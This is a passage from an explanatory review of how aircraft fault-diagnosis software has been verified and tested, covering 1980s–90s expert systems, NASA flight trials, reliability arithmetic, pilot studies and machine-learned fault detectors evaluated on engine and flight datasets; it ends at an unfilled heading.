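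One example was a program that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. Nobody could easily define the best plan, but any acceptable plan had to keep the aircraft balanced while crews dropped equipment by parachute. A second, simple program could calculate the centre of gravity at each stage and reject any plan that unbalanced the aircraft. Diagnosis is harder to check in this way. A simple check could reject a diagnosis that names an engine whose readings are all normal, but it could not confirm that the named component is the broken one.

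Testers can still use several conventional techniques, such as running random cases, repeating old cases after every change, and asking experts and programmers to read through the rules together. A set of rules has no fixed sequence, so testers cannot follow paths through the code, but they can make sure that each rule applies in at least one test and fails to apply in another. Rushby also recommended changing the inputs slightly to see whether the answer changes abruptly. If engineers have an accurate model of the machine, they can put faults into the model, pass the resulting symptoms to the program and compare its diagnosis with the known fault. An expert then does not have to judge every case, but this method cannot reveal faults that the model represents wrongly.

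Methods for predicting a program's reliability from its past failures did not apply to expert systems. Rushby found no systematic failure data for any artificial intelligence software.

### Consistent, complete and still wrong

Researchers had also written programs to find mistakes in the rules themselves. Broadly, a set of rules is consistent if it never leads to contradictory conclusions, and complete if it leads to a conclusion for every possible input. Lockheed's program CHECK searched for pairs of rules with the same conditions but opposite conclusions, chains of rules that looped back to their starting point, values that no rule covered, and conclusions that nothing used.

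Rushby showed that checking pairs is not enough. His example used abstract symbols, but it works with four rules about an engine:

- If oil pressure is low or vibration is high, suspect the engine.
- If oil pressure is low or the indicator has failed its self-test, suspect the indicator.
- If the engine is suspect, shut it down.
- If the indicator is suspect, do not shut the engine down.

No two of these rules have the same conditions and opposite conclusions, so comparing them in pairs reveals no conflict. But when oil pressure is low, all four apply and the program recommends both actions. To find the conflict, a checker has to trace each recommendation back to the inputs that can produce it, then test whether any input produces both.

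A similar calculation can find cases that the rules miss. Rushby took a published set of rules that classified a quantity as high, medium or false, and gave it to a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments. The prover could not show that the rules covered every case because, under one condition, they dealt with values below 6 and above 6 but not with 6 itself. When he changed "less than 6" to "6 or less", the proof succeeded in a couple of seconds.

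These checks can find errors, but rules can be consistent and complete and still be wrong. If every rule for a broken fan named the turbine instead, a checker would find no problem. Rushby described how a researcher named Pearce compared two programs that diagnosed faults in a satellite's electrical system. The first had 110 hand-written rules, in which a checker found seven problems, and it diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. The second had 75 rules generated automatically from a model of the system. The checker found no problems in it, it diagnosed all 14 failures, and it took half as long to develop. Fourteen cases is a small sample, but Rushby thought the approach very promising because engineers could examine the model instead of the rules.

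### What a proof can establish

Since nobody can run every case, Rushby proposed proving mathematically that a program meets its minimum requirements. His example was a toy program for packing groceries, which has about 8 × 10⁷⁷ possible cases for orders of up to 100 items. The program treats a bag as full when it holds 6 large, 12 medium or 24 small items. A bag breaks at 30 pounds, large items weigh up to 4 pounds each, and medium and small items weigh up to 2.

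The proof doesn't require running any cases. An empty bag is safe, so the bags will always be safe if no rule can turn a safe bag into an unsafe one. The rules for large and medium items can never produce a bag heavier than 24 pounds. The rule for small items can add a 2-pound item to a bag that already weighs 28 pounds, so the program is unsafe.

It is harder to say what to prove about a diagnostic system. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989), in *Formal verification of AI software*, identified two ways of specifying expert systems formally, each for a different class of system. Constraint satisfaction lists the conditions that an answer, such as the loading plan, must meet. Model inversion starts with an engineering model that predicts the symptoms of a given fault, and diagnosis runs that model backwards, from symptoms to faults. They also developed a formal definition of consistency, which Rushby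 had found missing from the earlier checking programs. A proof based on model inversion can show that a diagnosis follows from the model, but not that the model matches the aircraft.

*Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery* (Rushby and Crow, 1990) applied these ideas to a real program, a 104-rule prototype for diagnosing faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with gas thrusters that let an astronaut fly outside the Shuttle. If the program received no command from the hand controls or gyroscope, it ran forever. If it received two commands at once, it reported, without testing anything, that the backpack was working correctly.

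The program also failed completely if someone rearranged its rules in certain ways. Its developers had apparently assumed that the inference engine would try earlier rules first. The engine did so, but its documentation warned that this order was not guaranteed. An attempt to prove that the program ran its tests in the right sequence failed for the same reason.

Rushby and Crow reproduced the program's functions in 100 lines of BASIC, an ordinary programming language; the original had 1,500. They doubted that rule languages were suitable for such critical work, but still thought artificial intelligence had much to offer in fault diagnosis, preferably through models. The case is weaker evidence against expert systems in general, because the program was an early demonstration and mostly followed a fixed procedure that did not suit rules.

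### Dryden's practical case

Engineers at NASA's Dryden facility, who had to approve experimental software for flight, were more optimistic. Duke (1988), in *Application of Flight Systems Methodologies to the Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, argued that the expert systems of the time did not learn and were predictable despite their complexity, so Dryden could qualify them for flight by its usual procedures. Duke thought the biggest obstacle might be advocates who made the programs sound mysterious.

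Dryden's procedures combined design reviews, simulation, written reports of every discrepancy and an independent review before flight. They became stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grew. Software whose failure could only waste resources or give inaccurate results might need just an offline simulation. If a failure could end the mission, a pilot had to fly a real-time simulation. If it could kill people, the simulation generally had to include the actual flight hardware. Engineers could leave known problems unfixed as long as they showed them to the reviewers.

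Duke proposed starting with a task that engineers already understood, then making the program and the methods for checking it more ambitious together. His example was a ten-rule autopilot that held an F-15 fighter at a chosen altitude. The first version worked very well from some starting conditions and poorly from others. Revising the prototype several times helped the engineers write the missing requirements, including that the autopilot should stay within 50 feet of the chosen altitude.

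The amount of testing grew quickly even for this small program. Each flight condition, meaning a combination of altitude and speed, needed at least eight tests, not counting equipment failures. The full autopilot would control the aircraft in three ways, and Duke expected to test every combination of the eight tests for each, or 512 tests per flight condition. Engineers also had few tools for analysing rules and could not easily test them separately, so they would have to test the program as a whole.

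Although Duke and Rushby reached different conclusions, both wanted written requirements, and both would accept a program that did not always find the best answer as long as it never gave an unacceptable one. Culbert, Riley and Savely (1987), in *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems*, had also concluded that developers could verify such systems if they documented the requirements properly. But Duke's example, an autopilot, avoided the hardest part of diagnosis, which is checking whether the answer is right. An altimeter shows whether an autopilot is holding its altitude, but confirming a diagnosis may require an inspection. Duke also noted that Dryden's experience approving one-off research aircraft was narrower than what commercial operations required.

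The FAA also studied the question. *Artificial intelligence and expert systems for avionics* (Harrison, Saunders and Saraceni, 1993) drew on a technical report, written for the agency, that covered certification. The FAA's *Research Reports* page states that its software research does not represent official policy or guidance, so such work did not bind developers. In 1993 the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, testified that the FAA had not given its certification staff the guidance and training they needed to improve their technical competence.

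### Three billion hours without a failure

Instead of relying on these arguments, a developer might try to show that the program is safe by running it for long enough without a failure. A program that fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour has a probability of e^(−λT) of running for T hours without failing. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the test must be long enough that a program failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives T = −ln(0.05)/λ, or about 3/λ hours.

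| Severity of failure | Highest acceptable rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 copies running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |

A single failure during the test would mean starting again or testing for longer. The result also applies only to the version tested, and only if the test inputs resemble those it will meet in service.

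Butler and Finelli examined two possible ways around this limit in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One was to track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix mistakes, then extrapolate. They applied this to data from six programs. Even if the trend continued, finding the last mistake that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

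Another approach was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If their failures were independent, two would almost never fail together. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. For very reliable programs, testing cannot establish whether failures are independent. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would then underestimate the system's failure rate several hundredfold. The same problem can arise when a system requires two fault detectors to agree.

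Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concluded that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, objected that they can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli had accepted that testing could establish moderate reliability.

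### What an advisory program must still show

The billion-hour figure applies to failures that could destroy the aircraft. A program that only displays a diagnosis, while the certified alerts and checklists keep working, might cause no more than a major failure. It would then need about 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year could accumulate in one year. The program could run during that time without showing its diagnoses to the crew, but mechanics would have to determine whether each one was right.

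The developer would also have to show that the program cannot block or delay the certified alerts, and that wrong advice would not lead the crew to make the situation worse. Calling a program advisory does not by itself make its failures less severe. Rushby repeated a common belief that people either rely on such aids completely or ignore them. A crew that relied on one might shut down a healthy engine on its advice, which could be catastrophic on a twin-engine aircraft whose other engine was failing.

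The rarity of faults limits how often a program can misdiagnose them. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours and the program misdiagnoses 1% of such faults, it gives a wrong diagnosis about once in a million hours. That rate would be acceptable for a major failure but not for a hazardous one. False alarms on healthy aircraft would add to these errors.

Testers can measure the misdiagnosis rate with far fewer than a billion cases. They need 299 representative faults, all diagnosed correctly, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, or 29 to show that it is below 10%. The test of Draphys used eight faults, and the program misdiagnosed one.

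### What changes when the program learns from data

Learned methods avoid some of these problems. A trained classifier has no rule order to disturb, and it normally gives the same output for the same input. Testers can also run it automatically on thousands of recorded flights to estimate its false alarm rate. However, engineers lose the readable rules. A neural network, a common kind of learned model, stores what it has learned in thousands or millions of numbers. Engineers usually can't trace a requirement to the numbers that meet it, and running every line of the code shows little about whether those numbers are right.

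Machine-learning models still lack a complete specification to be checked against, and in practice the training data take its place. The model therefore learns from records in which mechanics named the wrong cause of a fault, or which two experts would label differently. If the data include too few examples of a fault, the model has a gap much like a missing rule in an expert system, except that no checker can list it.

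A learned model usually has more possible inputs as well. A rule may depend only on whether oil pressure is low, but a learned model often takes in the readings themselves. Thirty readings with 100 possible values each have 10⁶⁰ combinations, even without counting past readings. Small changes in the input can still alter the answer sharply, so Rushby's advice to vary test cases slightly remains useful. His proposal to test against a simulation is also still useful, but if the same simulation supplied the training data, the model may have learned the simulation's errors, and the test won't reveal them.

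Testing hours are calculated the same way for expert systems and learned models, because the calculation depends only on how often the program fails. Any change to a program weakens the evidence from earlier tests, and retraining can change a learned model's answers to all inputs at once. A model that kept learning in flight would no longer be the version that engineers had tested. According to the aviation publication The Air Current, the first version of an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft will cover only models frozen after training.

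## Trials on research aircraft and with pilots in simulators

NASA also tried diagnostic software on working aircraft. A flight trial can show whether a program keeps up with live, noisy data and detects faults that engineers planted. It reveals little about rare natural faults, because a few dozen flights will probably include none. Experiments with pilots and mechanics test whether a program helps them make better decisions, but simulator experiments also depend on faults that the researchers chose.

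### Dryden's flight status monitor

Duke and Regenie designed their flight status monitor for research aircraft with digital flight controls. Many of these aircraft were too unstable to fly without their computers, so engineers on the ground monitored the control system's health using data radioed down. On early flights of one aircraft, HiMAT, an engineer had to watch more than 100 lights, work out what they meant and recommend what to do. The control system in Duke and Regenie's example had 66 failure indicators and 30 status indicators, each updated 40 times a second, for a total of 3,840 values a second.

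The aircraft's own computers set these indicators, and the monitor interpreted combinations of them. It first counted the failures among sensors of the same type, then applied rules to find the consequences. Under one rule, failure of the pitch rate gyroscopes meant that the control mode that damped pitching had failed too. Another rule recommended ejection if both the primary and backup control systems had failed. The monitor then assessed whether the aircraft could still complete its mission and what the worst result of one more failure would be. Duke and Regenie divided the rules into groups because the running time grew roughly exponentially with the number of rules applied.

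The team planned to start with recorded and simulated data, then run a piloted simulation with real flight hardware, then use the monitor in the control room, and finally send its advice to the pilot by radio. The first version, written in the programming language LISP, proved unsuitable. According to *Real-time application of knowledge-based systems*, the team had no method for testing it in stages and identifying problems, and this "led to an impractical system". Dryden responded by creating a facility where engineers could try prototypes in real time, and expected an F-18 to be assigned to the facility in late 1988.

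Dryden also worked with Britain's Royal Aerospace Establishment to make the monitor fast enough for live use. The partners rebuilt its knowledge base with MUSE, a British toolkit for expert systems (*A knowledge-based flight status monitor for real-time application in digital avionics systems*). Butler, Graves and colleagues (1989) described the result as a prototype in *An American knowledge base in England* and expected it to make test flights safer by giving engineers quick access to the information they needed.

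*A Rule-Based System for Real-Time Analysis of Control Systems* (Larson and Millard, 1992) describes a later Dryden program that processed data from a real flight. Larson and Millard wrote its rules for the X-31A, an experimental aircraft with vanes that deflected its engine exhaust. The program translated 430 failure codes into text and could display about 200 other messages. Before applying its rules, it checked that the data were live and looked for gaps in the radio signal, which could trigger false messages.

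Larson and Millard replayed a recording of one X-31A flight through the program. It reported that the aircraft exceeded a limit four times in a 27-minute portion. It also output the reasons a spin recovery mode had not engaged when the pilot selected it. The aircraft was flying at 386 knots, above the mode's 200-knot limit, and its airspeed data had not failed.

The component failures in the published extracts came from the built-in test before take-off, which switched off the electrical paths to each control surface in turn. When both paths to an actuator were off, the program replaced the separate messages with one reporting that the actuator had failed. The replay therefore tested whether the rules could summarise known conditions, but did not test diagnosis of an unexplained fault. Larson and Millard found the results encouraging but thought it too early to expect fewer staff in the control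 room.

### Planted faults on an F-15

In late 1989 and early 1990, Dryden flew an F-15 fighter with a self-repairing flight control system in a programme sponsored by the US Air Force. The system detected damage to a control surface so that the computers could use the other surfaces to compensate. It also included an expert system that identified failed components for mechanics.

Stewart (1992) explained in *Integrated Flight Propulsion Control Research Results Using the NASA F-15 HIDEC* that the damage was simulated. The pilot selected a fault in the right stabilator, one of the two horizontal tail surfaces. Software then held the surface still or moved it as if 50%, 80% or 100% of its span were missing. The pilot could cancel the fault with a switch on the control stick.

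The system used a sequential probability ratio test to locate the fault. The test calculates how many times more likely each new reading would be if the fault were present than if it were absent, and multiplies these ratios together as readings arrive. If every reading is twice as likely with the fault, seven independent readings favour the fault by 2⁷, or 128 to 1. The test reports a fault when the product rises above an upper limit, rejects it when the product falls below a lower limit, and otherwise continues with more readings.

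The system detected every stuck stabilator. When part of the surface was missing, it also detected every fault but verified only 60% of them. Stewart reported no false detections. The system's estimate of how much of the surface remained was within the 20% tolerance only 51% of the time. Stewart found that performance depended directly on the accuracy of the onboard simulation that predicted how the aircraft should respond.

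In one test with 80% of the surface missing, the system detected the damage after 1.25 seconds, as the pilot began to bank. It started to compensate 0.35 seconds later and finished 2.2 seconds after the damage began. That was much slower than the 0.1 seconds Bonnice and Baker had considered necessary for a significant actuator failure. NASA's pilots still judged the compensation satisfactory, and it helped most when the stabilator had jammed at 6 degrees.

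The maintenance expert system dealt with intermittent faults. NASA's *F-15 Flight Research Facility* (2000) states that ground crews often spent up to 60% of their time trying to reproduce and correct failures that had occurred in flight. For example, a loose connection may open only under the load of a hard turn and work normally in the hangar. *Flight demonstration of a self repairing flight control system* (Urnes, Stewart and Eslinger, 1990) described how the program combined built-in test results with sensor readings while the aircraft was still manoeuvring.

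The pilots flew manoeuvres designed to trigger six fault scenarios. In the table, 1 g is normal gravity, and the augmentation system is the electronics that steady the aircraft and improve its response to the stick.

| Manoeuvre | Main indication | Cause to be found |
|---|---|---|
| Turn above 3 g | Roll augmentation disengages | Connector on a pressure sensor fails under load |
| Small pitch movements at 1 g | None | Pin connecting the stabilator to its actuator |
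| Small pitch movements at 1 g | Pitch and roll augmentation disengage | Hydraulic fault in the stabilator actuator |
| 2 g turn | Autopilot disengages | Navigation platform loses stabilisation under load |
| 5 g turn | Pitch and roll augmentation disengage | Circuit card in the pitch computer comes loose under load |
| Pull-up | Augmentation disengages | Friction in the right angle-of-attack sensor |

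The hydraulic fault and the loose circuit card had the same main indication, so the program needed other evidence, such as the manoeuvre, to tell them apart. Stewart described the program as adept at finding intermittent faults, but gave no count of correct diagnoses or false alarms. The trial covered only six faults, all of which the developers had prepared for.

### Learned monitors on flight hardware

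Anderson and Aylward (1993), in *Lab testing of neural networks for improved aircraft onboard-diagnostics on flight-ready hardware*, applied a neural network to the same maintenance problem, aiming to reduce the number of faults that mechanics could not reproduce and of working parts that they removed. The network was written in Ada, a language used for military software, and ran on an advanced vehicle management computer. They concluded from laboratory tests that future onboard systems could use such networks to detect intermittent failures and recognise false reports of failure. The tests addressed whether a neural network could run on an aircraft computer but could not establish how it would perform in flight.

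In 2005 NASA flew two machine-learned monitors on an F/A-18 fighter, which it used as a cheap substitute for a spacecraft. A flight cost about $8,000, compared with $100,000 for a small research rocket. *Integrated System Health Management (ISHM) Technology Demonstration Project Final Report* (Mackey, Iverson and colleagues, 2005) describes how engineers put a small computer in an unpressurised equipment bay. The computer received data from the aircraft but could not send any, and the pilot could switch it off.

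The first monitor, the Inductive Monitoring System (IMS), learned from earlier flights which engine readings normally occurred together. In flight, it separately measured how far the engine's behaviour and its operating conditions, such as throttle setting and altitude, differed from the training data. If only the engine's behaviour was unusual, a fault was more likely, but if both were unusual, the aircraft might simply be doing something new.

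The second monitor, BEAM, examined how readings from 26 engine sensors changed in relation to one another. For each pair of sensors, it compared the current correlation with the one it had learned, then averaged the differences to give each sensor a score from 0 to 1. The developers treated a score above 0.3 as significantly unusual and one above 0.5 as a strong anomaly.

The monitors flew 25 times between August and November 2005 and recorded complete data on 23 flights. Most of these flights had another purpose, such as pilot practice, sonic boom research or accompanying another aircraft. This gave the team a wide range of flying conditions but little control over them.

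On one flight IMS flagged low oil pressure in the right engine for about five seconds. The reading was within its fixed limit but low compared with 18 other measurements. The aircraft had just dived from about 49,000 feet to 3,200 feet, looped and rolled, and was upside down when the pressure fell. Ground staff supplied charts showing that low pressure was acceptable during such manoeuvres. Mackey and colleagues considered the detection encouraging because IMS had detected a condition that was new to it, although for a mechanic it would have been a false alarm. The team later changed IMS to account for extreme manoeuvres.

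BEAM also found sudden jumps in the right engine's exhaust temperature on two flights, each time after the engine had run at high power. In about half the flights, it found unusual relationships between the shaft speeds of both engines, and IMS detected these too. Engineers examined the data by hand but had difficulty finding a cause. Gaps in the monitors' training data may have led to the detections, since BEAM's training data included little from engines that were changing speed. No existing alarm sounded and the pilots reported nothing wrong, so the team could not confirm that any component was at fault.

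The team could not introduce a proper series of faults in flight because of the cost, the time and the risk to the aircraft. They arranged for pilots to shut down one engine instead, and NASA Tech Briefs' *Flight-Tested Prototype of BEAM Software* (2006) reports that BEAM identified these shutdowns. This was an easy test because shutting down an engine causes large changes in many readings at once.

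The two accounts give different impressions of the false alarm rate. NASA Tech Briefs reports that BEAM had no false alarms in about 60 hours of flight. Mackey and colleagues wrote that most of the unusual behaviour the monitors reported on the first 15 flights was due to incomplete training data and poorly defined operating modes. Their statement also covers IMS, which may explain part of the difference. NASA Tech Briefs also counts alerts for brief drops in oil and fuel pressure as successful detections of minor anomalies, which a mechanic who found nothing to repair would probably count as false alarms.

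Even if BEAM had no false alarms in 60 hours, that would show with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about one false alarm in 20 hours, by the same calculation that gave three billion hours for catastrophic failures. The trial was also unlikely to include a serious natural fault. If such a fault occurs once in 10,000 flight hours, the chance of one occurring in 60 hours is about 0.6%.

### Mechanics and pilots using the advice

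The US Air Force developed a diagnostic aid for technicians who repaired the F-16's flight controls. To explain the need for it, *Flight Control Maintenance Diagnostic System (FCMDS) Field Testing Results* reports that between a third and a half of maintenance hours on the F-15 and F-16 went to problems for which technicians found no defect. Nearly two-thirds of 900 technicians who answered a survey used their fault-finding manuals less than half the time.

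In the field test, the aid reduced the time to locate a fault by 25% and increased diagnostic accuracy by 92%, bringing novices up to the level of experts. The developers also expected it to cut the need for spare parts by 42%. If the accuracy figure is a relative increase in the share of correct diagnoses, technicians without the aid were right at most 52% of the time, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. That would have left much room for improvement, and experts would probably have gained less than novices.

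NASA's Langley Research Center studied whether predictions could give pilots more time to use advice. In one accident, a three-engine Eastern Airlines aircraft took off with oil seals missing. The crew shut down one engine after a low-oil alert. The other two engines then lost oil for 15 to 20 minutes before their alerts appeared, when it was too late to prevent near-catastrophic engine failure.

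In *Effects of Historical and Predictive Information on Ability of Transport Pilot*, Trujillo (1994) tested 18 airline pilots at a computer workstation. Each pilot watched a dial for five or ten seconds and then estimated how long the reading would take to reach an alert. The dial was either ordinary or had a marker showing the value five seconds earlier or five seconds ahead. Each pilot completed 72 trials.

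When a reading changed steadily, the predictive marker made it fairly simple to estimate the time left before an alert. Every trial ended with the reading 50 units from an alert. If the marker was five units ahead of the pointer, the reading was moving at one unit a second and would reach the alert in 50 seconds. In other trials the change slowed down, or sped up and then slowed down, so this calculation gave the wrong answer.

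The pilots preferred the predictive dial, but it did not make them more accurate. Their average error was about 20 seconds with the predictive dial, 21 seconds with the historical one and 18 seconds with the ordinary one. Their accuracy depended more on how the reading changed, with an average error of 13 seconds when it changed steadily and 26 seconds when it sped up and then slowed down.

The predictive marker was always exactly right, unlike a real prediction, so forecast errors do not explain the result. But the test was narrow. The marker showed a prediction only five seconds ahead, while the alerts were 20 to 80 seconds away, and the pilots did not have to fly an aircraft or choose an action. Directly displaying the time until an alert might have helped them more.

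Later experiments tested that kind of advice. Trujillo (1997), in *Pilot performance with predictive system status information*, noted that nobody had yet demonstrated its benefits quantitatively. Pilots in a simulator received either no prediction, a notice that a reading was changing abnormally, or the time left before the reading would trigger an alert. The alerts were four different lengths of time away, including one, five and 15 minutes, which gave the pilots more time to act than in the workstation test. Trujillo (1998), in *Pilot Mental Workload with Predictive System Status Information*, used the same three conditions to study whether predictions added to pilots' mental workload. Trujillo, Bruneau and Press, in *Predictive Information*, examined whether a prediction should appear with the reading or among the alerts.

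Twelve US airline crews responded significantly better to failures in Langley's Boeing 737-800 simulator when they had diagrams explaining the current state of the aircraft's systems and simplified interactive checklists. The trial did not test a program that diagnosed unfamiliar faults.

A diagnostic program can also make decisions worse. Researchers have documented people and rule-based expert systems performing poorly together. These systems are built on the assumption that their model is correct and that every symptom comes from a real malfunction, and a crew that relies on one may pay less attention to the instrument readings. Trujillo's 1994 experiment could not test this risk because the predictions it used were never wrong. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to give some crews false advice, such as a fire warning for a healthy engine, and see whether they check the other instruments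 before shutting the engine down.

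## How learned fault detectors work and what they score on test data

The two monitors that NASA flew on an F/A-18 in 2005 learned from recordings of earlier flights. Engineers can also train a program on examples of known faults, or on the histories of engines that ran until they failed. Most of these programs use one of four designs. Depending on the design, the program outputs a predicted reading, a score for how unusual a flight is, the name of a fault, or the number of flights a component has left.

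### Predicting what a healthy reading would be

A learned model of normal behaviour does the same job as the engine simulation in Faultfinder's monitor, but engineers fit it to data instead of building it from physics. They collect recordings from flights with no known fault and choose a reading to predict, such as exhaust temperature, from other readings taken at the same moment, such as altitude, air temperature and throttle setting. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions are as close as possible to the measured values. In flight, the software raises an alarm if the measured value differs from the prediction by more than a threshold.

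The choice of inputs affects which faults the software can detect. If a damaged engine burns extra fuel and runs hot, a model that uses fuel flow as an input may correctly predict the high temperature, so the residual stays small and the software misses the fault.

A common threshold is three standard deviations, or three sigma. The standard deviation measures how widely a healthy engine's residuals spread around zero. If those residuals follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them fall outside the threshold. Software that checks once a second makes 3,600 checks an hour, so it would raise about ten false alarms an hour.

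The software could instead wait until three checks in a row exceed the threshold. If the errors are independent, the probability of this happening without a fault is 0.0027³, or about two in 100 million. That amounts to one false alarm in about 14,000 hours, but waiting delays real alarms by two seconds.

Real sensor errors are correlated over time. A sensor that reads slightly high now will probably still read high a second later, and a model that predicts badly in steep descents will do so throughout the descent. Suppose that after one residual exceeds the threshold, the next has a 50% chance of exceeding it too. The ten or so excessive residuals in an hour would then form about five runs. A quarter of these would last for at least three checks, so the software would raise a false alarm roughly every 50 minutes. Engineers therefore need to count false alarms on recordings of real, healthy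 flights that they kept out of training, because a model's errors are usually smaller on its own training data.

### Reconstructing or grouping healthy data

An anomaly detector can examine many readings together. One common type, the autoencoder, is a neural network that learns to compress a stretch of flight data into fewer numbers and rebuild the original from them. Engineers train it only on healthy flights, so it should rebuild familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. The average difference between the original and the rebuilt copy is the flight's anomaly score, and a score above a threshold raises an alarm.

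Other detectors group similar sets of healthy readings and score each new set by its distance from the nearest group. The IMS monitor on the F/A-18 used this approach.

Averaging errors across all sensors and the whole flight can hide a small fault. Suppose a recording covers 17 sensors with similar errors, and a fault triples one sensor's error during 5% of the flight. The average error rises by 2 × 0.05 / 17, or about 0.6%. A change of weather or pilot could easily have a larger effect. *A Large-Scale Annotated Multivariate Time Series Aviation Maintenance Dataset from the NGAFID* (Yang and Desell, 2022) gives the example of a pilot performing a barrel roll in an aircraft with a leaking gasket. The roll would change the readings far more than the leak.

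### Training a classifier on labelled faults

A classifier takes a stretch of readings and outputs a probability for each possible label. It is trained on stretches that people have labeled. Many classifiers for flight data are convolutional networks, which slide short filters along the recording. Each filter responds to a particular pattern, such as a sudden drop in pressure, and later layers combine these responses to detect longer patterns. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the correct label.

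The probabilities usually add up to 100% across the labels the engineers supplied, so a fault of any other kind will receive the name of a known fault or the label "healthy".

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pneuma*, compared classifiers with anomaly detectors on 71,451 airline flights by Airbus A320s and A321s and Boeing 777s and 787s. The data cover the bleed air system, which on most airliners takes hot compressed air from the engines to supply other systems. The 787 instead uses electric compressors for its cabin air. Maintenance records confirmed the faults, which fell into nine combinations of aircraft type and fault. The last 100 flights before a fault counted as warning flights. Normal flights had to fall outside the period from 500 flights before any fault to 50 flights after it.

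An airline may not need to flag all 100 warning flights, since flagging ten would still give mechanics time to act. Lin and colleagues therefore set each program's threshold to catch 10% of the warning flights, then measured its precision. The best classifier averaged 60% across the nine combinations, while the best of five specialised anomaly detectors averaged 23%. In every combination, the highest-scoring classifier beat the highest-scoring detector. The gap was widest for a faulty pressure-sensing line on the A321 (100% against 10%) and narrowest for a pressure-regulating valve on the A320 (36% against 31%).

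More complicated detectors did not necessarily perform better. A simple linear model trained to reconstruct healthy flights scored 29%. Lin and colleagues concluded that learning what is normal is not enough to detect faults like these, because healthy flights vary so much and early symptoms are so weak.

The comparison favoured the classifiers in one respect, because they trained on examples of the same fault they had to find. It did not test the anomaly detectors' main advantage, their ability to flag unforeseen faults. To test that, researchers would have to leave a type of fault out of the classifiers' training data and see which programs flagged it. Precision would also be lower for an airline where warning flights are rarer than in the test.

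### Estimating how many flights are left

A regressor outputs a quantity instead of a label. To estimate remaining useful life, it uses readings from one or more recent flights to predict the number of flights until failure. Engineers find the training target by counting back from the flight on which the component failed, so they need many complete histories that end in failure. Because airlines try hard to prevent such failures, researchers mostly use data from simulated engines.

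They also usually put a limit on the target, because a new engine shows few signs of whether it will last for 200 more flights or 300. *Liquid Latent State Dynamics for Interpretable Turbofan Degradation Modeling* (2026) uses the common limit of 125 flights:

target = min(flights left, 125) / 125

For an engine that fails after 200 flights, the target is 1 until flight 75, then falls to 0.8 at flight 100, when 100 flights remain, and 0.2 at flight 175. The regressor does not have to distinguish between remaining lifetimes longer than 125 flights, so a good score is little evidence of how useful its predictions would be for planning maintenance further ahead than that.

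Most of these studies use C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of a large turbofan engine, and the data sets that NASA generated with it. As *Hybrid quantum recurrent neural network for remaining useful life prediction* (2025) explains, each engine starts with a small, random amount of wear. A chosen fault then grows until the engine crosses a failure threshold, and the simulation adds noise to the sensor readings. The data contain one snapshot per flight, with 21 sensor readings and three operating settings. The training histories run to failure, while the test histories stop earlier. *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) describes the usual task, estimating how much life the engine has left at the last snapshot.

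There are four sets, listed here with figures from *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life* (2026):

| Set | Training engines | Test engines | Operating conditions | Fault types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| FD002 | 260 | 259 | 6 | 1 |
| FD003 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| FD004 | 249 | 248 | 6 | 2 |

FD001 is the easiest set and the most widely reported. All its engines operate under the same condition and have a deteriorating high-pressure compressor. The quantum network and time-series retrieval studies used only this set. A small error on FD001 shows that a regressor can track one known kind of wear in steady conditions, whereas airline engines wear in many ways and fly in all kinds of weather.

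N-CMAPSS is a more realistic successor. According to *CruiseBench* (2026), it feeds recorded profiles of real flights into the simulation, covers climb, cruise and descent, and makes wear depend on how each engine has operated. The engine, its faults and its sensor readings are still simulated. N-CMAPSS also has far fewer engines in each set. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) lists three sets, each with six to nine training engines and three to six test engines. Each engine supplies a lot of data, but three test engines cannot represent the variation in a fleet.

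Labels in both collections are exact, because the simulation defines the moment of failure. Real maintenance records are much less clear.

### Real flights with uncertain labels

The National General Aviation Flight Information Database, or NGAFID, collects recordings from small aircraft. Yang and Desell combined some of these recordings with five years of maintenance records to create a public data set. It contains 28,935 flights by Cessna 172s, single-engine training aircraft, at one flight school. Each recording has 23 readings a second, including cylinder temperatures, oil pressure and battery voltage. The flights took place before and after 2,111 unplanned repairs, which fall into 36 types.

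A flight's label depends on whether it came before or after a repair. No one inspected the aircraft for the fault after each flight. The school could not fly an aircraft with a known problem, so pilots or mechanics noticed each fault during or after the last flight before its repair. On earlier flights, the fault may have been too small to affect the readings, or may not have existed. A flight after the repair counts as healthy even if the aircraft had a different, undiscovered fault.

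Yang and Desell built a benchmark from flights within two days of a repair, limited to the 19 more common fault types. It contains 5,602 flights before repairs and 5,844 after them. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Their best model classified flights as before or after a repair with 76% accuracy, compared with 51% for always answering "after".

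Naming the fault was much harder. When the possible labels were "after repair" and each of the 19 faults, the best model was right 56% of the time. Always predicting "after repair" would again score 51%, so the model had learned little about telling the faults apart. In over 95% of cases, the models predicted either "after repair" or one of the two most common faults.

### How test flights leak into training

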